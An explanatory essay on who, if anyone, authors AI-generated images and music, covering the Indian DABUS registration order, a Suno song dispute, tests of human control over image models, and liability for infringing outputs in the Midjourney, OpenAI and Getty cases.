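Copying is also harder to rule out when a commercial model that learned from other people's illustrations produces a picture of a fox. Pandit noted that no clear material on the record proved that DABUS had copied an earlier work, and DABUS was unlikely to have copied another artist's picture because its visual inputs were Thaler's own photographs.

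### Why the last step does not decide authorship

Thaler argued that DABUS was the "immediate and operative cause" of the picture and that he was only an upstream cause. He accepted that DABUS could not own anything, but named it as the author for the sake of accuracy. He said that listing himself instead would credit him with a picture he did not make and perhaps could not have made, and would put AI output on the same footing as human skill.

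Pandit replied in paragraph 91 that section 2(d)(vi) is about "legally attributable causation, and not merely" the last computational act. The person who causes a work can be different from the system that generates it. Pandit compared this to the making of a book. Editors, typists, proofreaders and printers all take part, some of them after the writer has finished, but the law still names the writer as the author.

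The comparison explains why being last in the chain doesn't make DABUS the author, but it gives much weaker support for the claim that Thaler is. The writer of a book chooses its words and a typist normally adds nothing to them, whereas DABUS determined every colour and shape in the picture. In paragraph 84, Pandit described the book's author as the person "whose main idea went into the creation of the work". The U.S. Copyright Office would say that copyright does not protect someone who contributes only the main idea.

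The order has a better basis in the ordinary meaning of "cause". Pandit consulted dictionaries and concluded in paragraph 97 that the clause refers to the person responsible for bringing the work into existence. But Pandit adds in paragraph 98 that owning, designing or developing a computer system does not by itself make someone the author of all its output. There must be a sufficient legal connection between what the person did and the particular work.

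The provider of a commercial image model designs and owns the system but usually knows nothing about a given fox image, so under paragraph 98 a claim based only on having built the model would fail. The same question is still open in Britain.

Pandit held in paragraph 107 that Thaler had the required connection. Thaler had conceived and configured the system, supplied his own photographs, curated the words, written the descriptions and started the process that led to the picture. Together, these acts gave him an "immediate nexus" with the work, and no one else had done any of them.

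It is unclear how many of these acts concerned this picture in particular. If DABUS had produced a hundred images from the same photographs and sentences, Thaler's training work would have contributed equally to all of them. Only starting the process, and perhaps deciding to publish the result, would be specific to this one. By contrast, the designer who types "a fox in a red coat" has at least said what the picture should show.

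### Why autonomy does not break the chain

Thaler's strongest point was that DABUS, once running, needed no human involvement. Pandit distinguished executing a work from conceiving it. The order explains in paragraph 111 that a system can run by itself and still work within an architecture, objectives, parameters and training method that a person set. Its autonomy therefore does not displace "the person who designed and initiated that process".

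Pandit applied this to DABUS in paragraph 112. The system did not design its own architecture, choose its training method, supply its inputs or decide that the picture should exist and be public. Pandit had asked Thaler in June whether DABUS had done these things itself. He added in paragraph 113 that if running autonomously were enough, every autonomous process would become a separate source of legal authorship. He concluded in paragraph 114 that the Indian test is one of causation and does not depend on who or what generated the final form.

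Thaler also pointed out that a company can be the author of a film, so an author under Indian law need not be human. Pandit accepted this but answered that a company is already a legal person before it makes a film. The same goes for a Hindu idol, which Indian law recognises as a legal person for limited purposes and which can act in court through a human representative. The representative doesn't create the idol's legal personality, so a human who offers to act for DABUS can't make the software a legal person.

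The reasoning about autonomy fits Thaler because he both designed the process and started it. With a commercial model, the provider fixes the architecture, parameters and training, and the user starts the process. Paragraph 111 credits a person who did both, but gives no guidance on dividing the credit between two people who each did one. If designing a system is not enough under paragraph 98, the user seems the likelier author, but most of what paragraphs 111 and 112 list in Thaler's favour does not apply to the user.

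### Why the registration failed

Pandit found that the picture was original and that Thaler had caused it to be created, but still refused to register it because the application named DABUS as the author.

In India the author is normally the first owner of copyright. Anyone else who claims ownership needs either a statutory exception, such as the one for employers, or a written assignment signed by the owner or an authorised agent. DABUS was not an employee and could not sign an assignment. Pandit added in paragraph 165 that owning the machine did not make up for the lack of an exception or assignment. The register also has to show people who want to use a picture whom to ask for a licence, and an entry would not show this if it named an author that can hold no rights and an owner with no link to that author.

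At the hearing on 24 June, Pandit gave Thaler the chance to name himself as the author. Thaler would agree only if the register also recognised DABUS as the generator. Pandit treated this as a conditional offer, which could not correct the application (order, paragraphs 178 and 179), because a registrar may not rewrite an application into one the applicant has declined to make (187). Thaler may apply again with the correct author (190). He may also ask for a neutral remark about DABUS, though Pandit did not promise to accept one (183).

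Ryan Abbott, the law professor who represented Thaler at the hearings, describes the outcome differently. In *Indian Copyright Office makes landmark decision on AI-generated works* (2026), he calls the obstacle a separate procedural issue and says that Thaler's side had proposed naming Thaler as the author while explaining that the work was AI-generated. Both accounts probably refer to the same offer, but Abbott leaves out the attached condition that caused it to fail.

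### The initiator and the person in control

The order's description of the person who causes a work changes between paragraphs 108 and 127. In paragraph 108, that person is "the initiator of the work", and the final step of production is irrelevant. Under paragraph 127, the person must also have exercised "such creative control" and made "such proximate and material arrangements" that it is fair to regard the work as theirs. It is not enough for a human to appear somewhere in the work's history, or even "upstream from an autonomous chain of generation".

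If the author is the person who initiates the work, an ordinary user of a commercial model easily qualifies. In version (a) of the fox poster, the single prompt, only the designer started the picture, so the designer is its author, provided it is original in the loose sense of paragraph 48. American and Chinese law would give that designer no rights in the picture. In version (c), the designer owns both the chosen fox and the 199 rejected ones.

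Under paragraph 127, the result depends on what the designer has to control. The arrangements are hardly a problem, since opening the service and writing the prompt are close to the picture in time and affect it. But if "creative control" means control over the picture's form, version (a) fails, version (b) depends on whether the 200 revisions had the effects the designer wanted, and only version (d), the planned poster, is reasonably safe. The picture in version (a) would then be original but have no author, because paragraph 98 excludes a provider that only built the system, even though the clause was meant to give computer-generated works an author.

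Thaler would fail that test too. He chose neither the elements of his picture nor their arrangement, he wrote no prompt, and "upstream from an autonomous chain of generation" describes his position rather well. Since Pandit held that he had caused the work, creative control must mean something looser here, such as control over the materials and the set-up. That looser test raises a different problem for ordinary users. The user of a hosted model has done only the last of the things listed in Thaler's favour in paragraph 107, which was to start the process. A designer who trains a small add-on model on her own drawings before she generates the fox comes much closer to what Thaler did.

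Paragraph 105 partly resolves this difficulty, because Pandit wrote there that expressions such as "creative control" and "effective cause" are only aids to description and that the test remains the words of the Act. Some of these expressions came from *Aalmuhammed v. Lee* (2000), in which an American appeals court refused to treat a consultant on the film *Malcolm X* as one of its authors despite his substantial contribution. Pandit used American cases as illustrations, not as binding authority. But paragraph 105 covers expressions "used above", so it may not apply to paragraph 127, which comes later and is worded as a statement of what a decision-maker has to identify.

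The more workable reading is that the initiator is normally the author and that paragraph 127 excludes people who are too remote from the work. This reading fits the verb "causes" and does not leave millions of everyday pictures without an author. It could also give a different result from the British rule when an advertising firm's AI agent orders a picture of a fox by itself. The firm started the campaign but arguably not the picture, so it may be too remote to be the author.

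Pandit confined the decision to Thaler's application, because the human role in AI-assisted work varies so much between systems and between works (paragraph 23). Pandit also limited the finding of originality to the material before the Registrar (paragraph 50) and left open whether applicants must tell the Office that they used AI (paragraph 185). A Midjourney user can cite the order for its reasoning on originality and on the last step, but not as a ruling on prompts, since the case had none.

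### A song with music from Suno

A more typical case had reached the Delhi High Court five months earlier. Dinesh Kumar wrote the lyrics of a song, "Teri Yaadon Ki Chadar Odhe", and made the music with the generator Suno in November 2025, while he held a commercial licence from the service. In January 2026 he sold the song to Tarun Chaudhary, who then sued several people for infringement with a co-claimant. They asked for 25 million rupees, the revenue from the song, and its removal from every platform. Google, which owns YouTube, was also a defendant.

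One defendant argued that Suno's terms give no assurance that any copyright exists in its output, so Kumar may have had nothing to sell. Google's lawyer relied on Thaler's American case, though she conceded that it concerned output made without human input.

Justice Tushar Rao Gedela of the Delhi High Court wrote in *Tarun Chaudhary & Anr. versus Kuldeep Meena & Ors* (order of 25 March 2026) that section 2(d)(vi) appeared to apply (paragraph 9), but he did not name Kumar as the person who caused the music to be created. The claimants had sued over the whole song, not the lyrics, and the judge thought it unclear whether anyone could claim copyright in a song whose music came from an AI tool (11 and 12). He made the Registrar of Copyrights a party (13) and declined to order an interim ban until he was at least provisionally convinced that the claimants had a copyright (24).

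Chaudhary gave the judge a certificate showing that the Copyright Office had already registered the song in his favour, which was awkward for the Registrar. The court's order does not record whether the Office knew about Suno when it issued the certificate.

Under the reasoning Pandit adopted in August, Kumar has a fair claim. He initiated the music, and Suno would not become its author merely by making the tool. Whether he had creative control depends on what he typed, which isn't in the order. Writing a song's words can influence its rhythm and length, but it is very different from composing the tune.

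The claimants could have made two easier arguments. Kumar's lyrics are ordinary human writing, and the agreement transferred his rights in them. The recording may also have an owner, even if the music does not. Indian law requires literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works to be "original", but it lists sound recordings separately and does not use that word for them. It names the producer as a recording's author, meaning the person who takes the initiative and responsibility for making it, and Kumar seems to fit that description. As with AI-generated video in Britain, this second claim would help against people who uploaded the recording itself, but probably not against a singer who gave a new performance of the same tune.

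### The appeal and the missing working paper

Thaler has appealed. Thyagarajan reports in *Delhi High Court to examine whether AI can be recognised as author* that Justice Purushaindra Kumar Kaurav asked for a response to the appeal on 26 November 2026 and listed the next hearing for March 2027.

Whether the court has to explain what causing a work involves may depend on what Thaler is asking for. Thyagarajan presents the appeal as a challenge to the ruling that an AI system cannot be an author. The court could dismiss that challenge simply because DABUS is not a legal person, without explaining causation. Abbott wrote in September that the planned appeal would seek to have Thaler himself recognised as "author and producer". That claim would bring the court closer to the difficulty in paragraphs 108 and 127. Even then, the Registrar has already agreed that Thaler caused the picture to be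 created, so neither side would have much reason to challenge that finding.

The government had meant to give its own answer by now. The Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), which includes the Copyright Office, set up a committee on AI and copyright in April 2025. The first part of DPIIT's *Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright* (2025) deals with training. A majority of the committee recommended letting developers train, without the owners' permission, on any copyrighted work they can lawfully access, in return for royalties at rates set by a government-appointed committee. The second part is to cover whether AI-generated works can have copyright, who their author is, whether authors' moral rights apply to them, and who is liable when an output infringes.

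In December 2025, Deccan Chronicle's *DPIIT Panel To Release Second Working Paper on AI, Copyrights* reported that an official had promised that second paper in about two months. *Centre plans second paper on AI-generated content* (Gupta, 2025) adds that it would consider how far human intervention such as prompting counts as creative labour. That question did not arise with Thaler's picture, which was made without a prompt. Thyagarajan's *Copyright Act being reviewed to address challenges posed by generative AI* reports that a minister told the lower house of Parliament, also in December 2025, that authorship and ownership were under examination.

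Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported that the committee still had not prepared the paper as of 4 October 2026. The Registrar's order therefore remains the fullest official account of who the author is, but it doesn't deal with liability. Pandit was interpreting a definition of "author", and that definition doesn't determine who is liable if the designer's fox turns out to come from someone else's book. A court might still be tempted to use the order's phrase about the person "responsible for" a work's coming into existence to decide who is liable for an infringing output.

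## Whether a person can control what they cannot predict

The Indian Registrar held that Stephen Thaler had caused a picture that he could not have foreseen. In the United States, unpredictability counts against people who use image models. The U.S. Copyright Office wrote that getting different outputs from identical prompts "further indicates a lack of human control". According to *Copyrighting AI and Art*, a commentary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, Jason Allen accuses the Office of a double standard because photographers keep their copyright even when chance plays a part in the picture.

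On the next page of its report, the Office wrote that the issue is the degree of human control, not the predictability of the outcome. The two statements are consistent if variation in the output is merely evidence of a lack of control. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because "control" can refer to several abilities, and a person can have some without others.

### Predicting, reproducing, limiting and correcting

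A person may be able to predict a result, reproduce it, limit the range of possible results, or reject a result and correct it.

| | Predict | Reproduce | Limit the range | Reject or correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Jackson Pollock dripping paint** | Roughly, but not each splash | No | Yes, by choosing colours, layers and movements | Both |
| **A wildlife photographer's unattended camera** | Not which animal will come | No | Yes, by choosing the angle, place and exposure | Can reject a frame or edit it |
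| **A throw of a die** | No | No | Only by choosing the die | Can throw again |
| **A second run with the same seed** | Yes, after seeing the first | Yes, almost exactly | The inputs leave one result | Can reject it, or change an input |

Prediction is a poor test of authorship. A user who reruns a model with the same seed, prompt and settings knows almost exactly what will appear, but adds nothing to the picture by doing so. Jackson Pollock knew much less about where his next splash of paint would land, yet he was the author of his paintings.

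A Chinese court counted it against Feng that she could not regenerate her images of butterfly chairs, but Pollock would have failed the same test, since he could not have painted the same canvas twice. A fixed seed can still help a user demonstrate control. If they keep the seed and change one word of the prompt, the difference between the two pictures is mostly due to that word.

Limits on the possible results count towards authorship only if the person sets them and they concern the form of the work. A die has only six possible results, far fewer than a prompt allows, but the manufacturer chose them, so the thrower gets no credit for the limit. A wildlife photographer's choice of angle and exposure meets both conditions, whichever animal turns up.

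A person can get a chosen result without predicting it by rejecting every other result. Someone who keeps throwing a die until it shows a six will get one after six throws on average, but they have only selected a face the die already had. According to the Copyright Office's summary, Japan's 2024 guidelines list the number of attempts and the user's selection among outputs as factors in whether an AI-generated work has copyright.

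Correction gives a person more control than rejection because it builds on what is already there. If a drip landed badly, Pollock could respond with the next one and leave the rest of the canvas as it was. The Office notes that he controlled the colours, the number of layers, the depth of texture and the placement of each addition, and used his own body movements to carry out these choices. The body movements can't be essential, since American courts have accepted authors who left the physical work to others. The Office quotes a more relevant requirement from the Kernochan Center, a copyright research centre at Columbia University, which wrote that an author "must be able to constrain or channel the program's processing". Both limiting and correcting meet that requirement.

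### A plan and its execution

In *Authors and Machines* (2019), Ginsburg and Budiardjo propose a two-part test for authorship. An author must conceive the work by forming a detailed creative plan for it, and must either execute that plan or control whoever or whatever executes it.

In Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*, the prince orders a stranded pilot to draw him a sheep. The pilot is the author of the drawing because the prince supplied only an idea. If the prince had specified the colour, the length and curl of the fleece, the roundness of the body and the openness of the eyes, he might have shared the authorship. He would have been the sole author only if the pilot had made no expressive choices, which seems unlikely in a drawing by hand.

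The court decided *Geshwind v. Garrick* (1990) on the second part. A producer of computer animation gave an animator a topographical map and suggestions for a fifteen-second simulated flight over Japan. The producer claimed to have given minute instructions on every aspect, but the court believed the animator, who had followed some suggestions and ignored others. A person whose model doesn't follow an instruction such as "no cake" is in much the same position as the producer.

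An author does not have to foresee the result. Abraham Zapruder meant to make a home movie of a presidential motorcade and filmed the assassination of John F. Kennedy, and a court did not question that he was the film's author. Ginsburg and Budiardjo conclude that an author's plan can consist of steps, such as choosing where to put the camera, which lens to use and when to start filming.

Ginsburg and Budiardjo use photographs that a macaque took of itself in Indonesia with David Slater's camera to test whether a person can be the author of an image they could not predict. If the monkey grabbed the camera, the pictures have no author, because Slater supplied only the equipment. If, as he says, Slater framed the shot, set the lighting and waited for a curious monkey to press the button, he is the author. In a third version, which they invented, he sets a timer, leaves and never comes back.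 They think he would still be the author of whatever the camera recorded, even if it was another animal eating the monkey.

They conclude the opposite about the artist Agnieszka Kurant, who feeds coloured crystals to termites and lets them build mounds. She had a plan and chose the colours, but the termites determined the shapes, so the mounds probably have no author.

Someone who prompts an image model takes deliberate steps that lead to a picture, as Slater did with his timer, but a short prompt determines much less of the picture. Once Slater has chosen the position, lens and timing, optics determines how whatever is in front of the camera will look. The prompt "a fox in a red coat" leaves most of the picture to the seed and the model's training. The designer in version (a) of the fox poster, who types one short prompt, is therefore more like Kurant. The designer in version (d), who has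 a plan and regenerates regions until the picture matches it, comes closer to Slater waiting for his monkey.

The article predates today's image models. It describes even the most advanced machines as little more than faithful agents of the people who design or use them, and a footnote adds that a computer cannot, at least for now, go off on a "frolic of its own". That is harder to accept when a model draws a cat reading a newspaper and gives it a human hand nobody asked for. But the article allows that some outputs are too remote from both the system's designer and its user, and it treats those as having no author.

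### Measuring the user's share in bits

The test doesn't specify how detailed a plan must be. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, propose a way to put a number on a person's contribution to a text. They use the mathematical theory of information, in which an unlikely outcome carries more information than a likely one. In bits:

I(y) = −log₂ p(y)

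Here p(y) is the probability that the model would produce the text y without any human input. I(y | x) is the same calculation after the model has received the input x. The input usually makes the text less surprising, and the human's share is the size of that drop relative to the total:

φ = (I(y) − I(y | x)) / I(y)

If a model can produce 1,024 equally likely images, singling out one takes 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A prompt that narrows the possibilities to 64 leaves 6 bits open, so it has fixed 4 of the 10, or 40%. If the software then shows four of the 64 and the user chooses one, the choice adds at most 2 bits, for a total of at most 60%. It adds less if some of the four look alike, and nothing if the user picks blindly.

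Xie and colleagues tested the formula only on text. They collected 2,000 each of paper abstracts, news articles, patent abstracts and poems, and had language models write new texts from less and less input. The models first got the whole text to polish, then only a summary, then a title and finally, except for the poems, a subject of a few words. The measured human share fell at each stage.

Three people then judged which text in each of 1,500 pairs contained more human contribution, and the formula agreed with their judgments on 95.93% of the pairs. However, the test included only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, which left out the close cases where a court would most want help. Most of the disagreements involved pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.2. In conversations between real users and ChatGPT, one request to edit a text scored 92.86%, and one request for creative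 writing scored 16.14%.

Xie and colleagues warn that a contribution of information is not the same as creativity or originality. Three examples show how far apart they can be:

- **The seed.** If the user also types in the seed, the prompt, settings and seed together leave only one image out of the 1,024, and the user's share becomes 100%. By that measure, Li, the claimant in Beijing, would have earned full credit for lowering his seed by one.
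- **The pick.** In version (c), the designer has the model make 200 images from one prompt. If only 64 are possible, about 61 of them will turn up, and choosing among those adds almost 6 bits. The designer would get credit for nearly all 10 bits although the model drew every line.
- **The unusual word.** After "the fox wore a red", the model in the earlier example gave "coat" a probability of 60% and "hat" 10%. A user who insists on "hat" contributes 3.3 bits, and one who insists on "coat" contributes 0.7. Neither has written anything that copyright protects.

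The team also has a method for estimating, from the finished text alone, the least that a person must have contributed. A low estimate means only that a model could have written the text from almost no input. A person who writes plain, predictable prose could get a low estimate for a text they wrote entirely themselves, so the method could mislead a court that has a disputed text and no records.

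### Outputs that hardly vary

The output of some recent image models varies much less than the Copyright Office's two cats would suggest. Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *It's Never Too Late*, found surprisingly little visual variation when they ran a fixed prompt repeatedly in SDXL-Turbo and FLUX.1 schnell, two fast image models. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, had people judge variety one feature at a time, such as the colour of the apples generated for "an image of an apple", and concluded that current models often produce images with little variety.

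Different seeds can produce similar pictures partly because some models are built for speed. *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling* (2026) explains that developers train some models to remove the noise in only a few rounds, and that the pictures these models draw from different seeds may be highly similar. *Breaking the Lock-in* (2026) found that part of the network settles on its course early, in the rounds when the overall layout forms. The seed strongly influences pose and palette in some models, but its influence is therefore probably much weaker in these faster ones.

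Variation between runs does not show that users lack control, because removing it would not give them control. A designer who gets the same seated fox from 200 seeds has had no more say in how it sits than one who gets 200 different foxes. The bit count has the same problem. If a developer makes a model faster, and a prompt that used to leave 64 possible images now leaves four as a result, the same words fix 8 bits instead of 4, and the user's share doubles by this measure.

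Developers can also make a model's outputs more varied with only a marginal change in how well they match the prompt, as the method in *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) did for two models. So when a claimant runs a prompt twice and gets two different pictures, as Feng did, the difference may come as much from how the developer built the model as from a vague prompt.

### How closely models follow detailed prompts

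A more useful way to test for control is to ask a model for something specific and check whether it appears. In *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts*, Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad (2026) took descriptions people had written of about 7,000 real photographs, gave the 48 hardest to four image models, and had other AI models grade the results. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image scored 84.8 out of 100 and FLUX.2 scored 82.3, while Ideogram 3.0 and Hunyuan 3.0 scored around 65.

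One detailed description of an existing photograph specified a car-shaped mailbox on a snowy road, with four large tyres and an address on its sign. FLUX.2 included the snow, the tyres and the address, but its mailbox didn't look like a car, and it added things the description hadn't mentioned. Two of the other models made the mailbox look like a car. So even good models given the same detailed description produced noticeably different mailboxes.

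The same Google model did much worse on harder prompts. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) contains 801 prompts with strict requirements, such as 23 dice that add up to 131, or a compass needle that points at the setting sun. On its strict scale, an image scores zero unless it meets every hard requirement. Gemini 3 Pro Image, also called Nano Banana Pro, scored 23.9 out of 100, and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.9. On GenEval, an older and easier benchmark, scores have risen from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90.

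A model that scores poorly on dice may still let a designer put the fox on the left. Hu and colleagues chose requirements that software could check, such as counts and angles, and avoided subjective ones such as style. According to Abdoli and colleagues, image models handle overall colour and composition more naturally than exact counts, and colour and composition matter more in copyright. But even a perfect score would show only that the picture contained what the prompt asked for, not who determined everything else.

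Hu and colleagues also tested language models that draw by writing code. GPT-6 Astra scored 40.5, although its pictures were less attractive. Code may matter more for authorship than the score suggests, because a user who can move one die by changing one number, without disturbing the other 22, can correct a picture much as Pollock could.

### Better obedience and better guesses

The U.S. Copyright Office tied its conclusion to the technology of the time, so better models could strengthen the user's claim. They seem more likely to do so by following more of what the user asks for than by better inferring what the user left unsaid.

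A GenOlympiad experiment shows how easily getting the requested picture can be confused with controlling it. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote each prompt before GPT-Image-2.5 received it. The strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0, and on tasks that involve working something out, like the dice, it rose from 6.5 to 55.8. For the dice, the rewriter had probably done the sum and listed the faces. The picture met the user's request, but the user had chosen none of the faces.

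The Office argues that when software rewrites a prompt, it recasts the human contribution, however detailed, into a different form. This is too sweeping, because someone who wrote a detailed prompt gains control if the rewriter keeps every instruction and gets the image model to follow more of them. The objection is much stronger for short prompts, because the rewriter has to invent what it adds. Software rewrites every prompt for the image model *i1* (2026) to match the length of the prompts in the model's training data, so a six-word request reaches the model with details the user may never have considered.

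A model that follows instructions more closely therefore helps only users who have made decisions for it to carry out. These can include the designer in version (b), who revises the prompt 200 times, but not the designer in version (a), who still asks only for a fox in a red coat.

Better guessing by the model could even make the two posters identical. Suppose a model has learned a designer's taste from months of conversation, and answers the short prompt with the fox on the left, looking back over its shoulder, with brass buttons on its coat and birches behind it. The designer is delighted and changes nothing. Another designer plans the same picture and produces it by regenerating one region after another. Under the American approach, only the second designer would have a claim to the arrangement.

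## Copies and trade marks in outputs: user or provider

Both designers would risk a lawsuit if the fox turned out to be a character from a children's book that is still in copyright. The copyright owner could sue the designer, who asked for a fox and printed it, or the provider, whose model drew it.

Anyone who prints and sells the posters is copying and distributing the picture, whoever made the first copy. It is harder to say whether the provider, the user or both made the copy that appeared on the screen when the picture was generated. The provider's liability depends largely on that question, because the provider normally does nothing with the picture afterwards.

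### Who presses the button

American copyright law does not require a direct infringer to have been careless or dishonest, but the defendant must have done the copying. Courts call this requirement volitional conduct. The name is slightly misleading, because judges mostly use it to decide who caused the copy, regardless of anyone's intent.

The volition requirement for direct copyright infringement goes back to *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995). A critic of Scientology posted writings by its founder to an online discussion group, and the computers of Netcom, which supplied the internet connection, automatically copied them while passing the messages on. The judge wrote that direct infringement needs "some element of volition or causation", which is missing when somebody else merely uses the defendant's system to make a copy.

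In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), a federal appeals court in New York considered a cable company whose customers could record programmes on the company's servers instead of a box at home. The judges held that the customer who ordered a recording made the copy. They compared the company to a shop where customers work the photocopiers themselves, and said it would be different if a customer asked an employee to make the copies.

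An image model also carries out commands automatically, so a subscriber who types "Darth Vader" could be the one who makes the picture. An article in the National Law Review suggests that the end user might be liable for this reason. But unlike someone photocopying a book, the subscriber supplies only a name, not the work being copied. The U.S. Copyright Office, quoted in the Singapore Academy of Law's (2026) review of infringement law, gives the example of a model that answers the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" with a near-copy of a portrait from its training data. The prompt contained no part of the photograph, so the expression must have come from the model.

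The cable case is consistent with this point, because the judges noted that the company had less control over what customers could record than over its video-on-demand service, for which it picked the programmes. Justice Scalia relied on the same contrast in his dissent in *ABC v. Aereo* (2014), writing that video-on-demand services respond automatically, like photocopiers, but choose the content. An image model falls between the recording service and video-on-demand. Its provider chose the training material, but probably in such bulk that nobody looked at most of the pictures.

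### What is left of indirect liability

If the user makes the copy, the provider may still be indirectly liable. A defendant is vicariously liable for infringement that it could control and from which it profited directly, and contributorily liable for helping somebody else infringe.

The Supreme Court narrowed contributory liability in March 2026, in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Cox, an internet provider, had kept serving subscribers it knew were pirating music. The Court held that a provider must intend its service to be used for infringement, and that knowing about the infringement is not enough. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it.

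Some claims against AI companies can meet that standard. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* describes a claim against the chip company NVIDIA that survived a motion to dismiss. NVIDIA allegedly included scripts in its AI toolkit that downloaded a dataset containing the claimants' books. The judge looked at those scripts rather than the whole toolkit, most of which had nothing to do with the books.

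A general-purpose image model is harder to fit into either category, so *Cox* makes it much more important who makes the copy. If the user does, a provider that knows its subscribers generate Darth Vader every day may not be liable for helping them.

### The studios against Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney on 11 June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed in September. Disney and Universal's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* covers both the possibility that Midjourney makes the copies itself and the possibility that its users make them. Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) notes that earlier suits against AI developers were mostly about training, while the studios concentrate on the pictures and videos that users produce.

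The studios compare Midjourney to a vending machine. The comparison is stronger than it looks because, although a vending machine obeys its customers as automatically as a photocopier does, its owner stocked it. Midjourney can answer that it never stocked a picture of Darth Vader in a supermarket, because no such picture existed until a subscriber asked for one. The scene was new, but the helmet, the cape and the rest of the protected character existed before the request.

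In July 2026 Midjourney asked the court to reject the contributory infringement claim, citing *Cox* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Citing Supreme Court's decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment*, 2026). It said that nothing showed it had displayed copyrighted material or encouraged users to make any (Mealey's, *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case*, 2026). The studios replied that *Cox* still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement, that their complaints contain plenty of evidence of intent, and that the motion did not address vicarious liability (MLex, *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney*, 2026). In its last filing on the motion, on 25 August, Midjourney argued that it is not responsible for what third parties do.

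Judge John Kronstadt had apparently not ruled by early December. A win for Midjourney would end only part of the case, because the studios' claims of direct and vicarious infringement would continue.

The vicarious claim may be the studios' best alternative to the direct claim. Midjourney charges for subscriptions and can refuse a prompt, and courts have usually looked for both profit and control. The direct claim may depend more on how Midjourney assembled its training data. *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (PayAuthors, 2026) reports that a court-approved protocol of 29 September requires Midjourney to copy the data for versions 4 to 8 of its model into storage that the studios' lawyers control. If the data shows that Midjourney deliberately collected film stills, it will look more like the owner of a vending machine, who chooses what the machine sells.

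A parallel suit against the Chinese video company MiniMax raises the question of whether a studio can type a prompt itself and then sue over the output, which AI Law Wiki (2026) lists among the disputed issues. If whoever types the prompt makes the copy, the studio has copied its own character and nobody has infringed. If the provider makes the copy, the studio is closer to an investigator who buys a pirated DVD for evidence. So courts can't decide how much these test prompts prove without deciding who made the copies.

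### The claims over ChatGPT's answers

In its New York lawsuit against OpenAI, The New York Times filed more than 100 pages of examples in which OpenAI's models had reproduced its journalism. In many of them, the newspaper's lawyers had supplied the opening words of an article. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein allowed both direct and contributory infringement claims to proceed, partly because of those examples, according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025).

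After *Cox*, the Times dropped its contributory infringement claim against OpenAI. In August 2026 Judge Stein permanently dismissed the news publishers' claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had materially contributed to users' infringement. He also refused to let the Times and the Daily News add new contributory theories against Microsoft, and ended those newspapers' claims that false attributions in ChatGPT's answers had diluted their trade marks. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) quotes the orders.

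In October 2025 Stein let a group of book authors proceed with their direct claim that ChatGPT's summaries and sequel outlines infringe their novels. According to IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025), he reproduced several of ChatGPT's summaries of George R. R. Martin's books in the ruling and found that one conveyed the feel of the original by "parroting the plot, characters, and themes". He had treated summaries of news articles differently because nobody owns facts, but a fox in a children's book is much more like Martin's characters than like news.

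In September 2026, OpenAI asked for judgment without a trial. Its brief in the news cases, *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), argues mainly that training is fair use, the American defence for certain unlicensed uses, and that copying in the output is extremely rare. OpenAI did not rely on the argument that its users make the copies. Its expert found 24 verbatim passages from the publishers' works in a sample of 20 million conversations, or 0.00012%. At that rate, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200. In the book cases, OpenAI (2026) puts the rate at 0.00007% at most, with typically a few dozen words copied each time.

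The publishers' experts also tried to force copies out of the models. According to OpenAI, they used more than 250 million prompts, along with non-public models and settings that ChatGPT's ordinary users don't have, but got partial copies of fewer than 2.6% of the works, with less than 4.4% of the text extracted from those works on average. OpenAI says that no ordinary user would think of such techniques, which comes close to saying that the experts are responsible for the copies. Matthew Sag, a law professor who supports OpenAI on this point, argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) that courts should look at outputs "under realistic conditions".

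These experiments are good evidence that some passages are in the model, since repeated prompting cannot produce a long passage that is in neither the prompts nor the model. They can't show how often readers use ChatGPT in place of a newspaper. Stein had not ruled on the motions by 2 November (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

A provider is in a weaker legal position when its chatbot searches the web than when it answers from what it learned in training, because the provider's software fetches the protected text. On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's highest court, recommended that the court treat chatbots' real-time retrieval and reuse of press articles as capable of infringing publishers' rights in some circumstances. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General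 ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarises his recommendation, which does not bind the judges.

### The watermark nobody asked for

In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London considered a provider's argument that its users were to blame for its model's outputs. Getty, a picture agency, prints watermarks reading "Getty Images" or "iStock" across the previews of its photographs. Some images made with Stability's model, Stable Diffusion, contained distorted versions of these watermarks, and Getty sued for trade mark and copyright infringement.

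A business infringes a British trade mark by using the mark, or sometimes a similar sign, in the course of trade without permission. Stability said it had not used Getty's marks. It argued that users caused the watermarks through their prompts, and that Getty had used contrived prompts to produce its examples.

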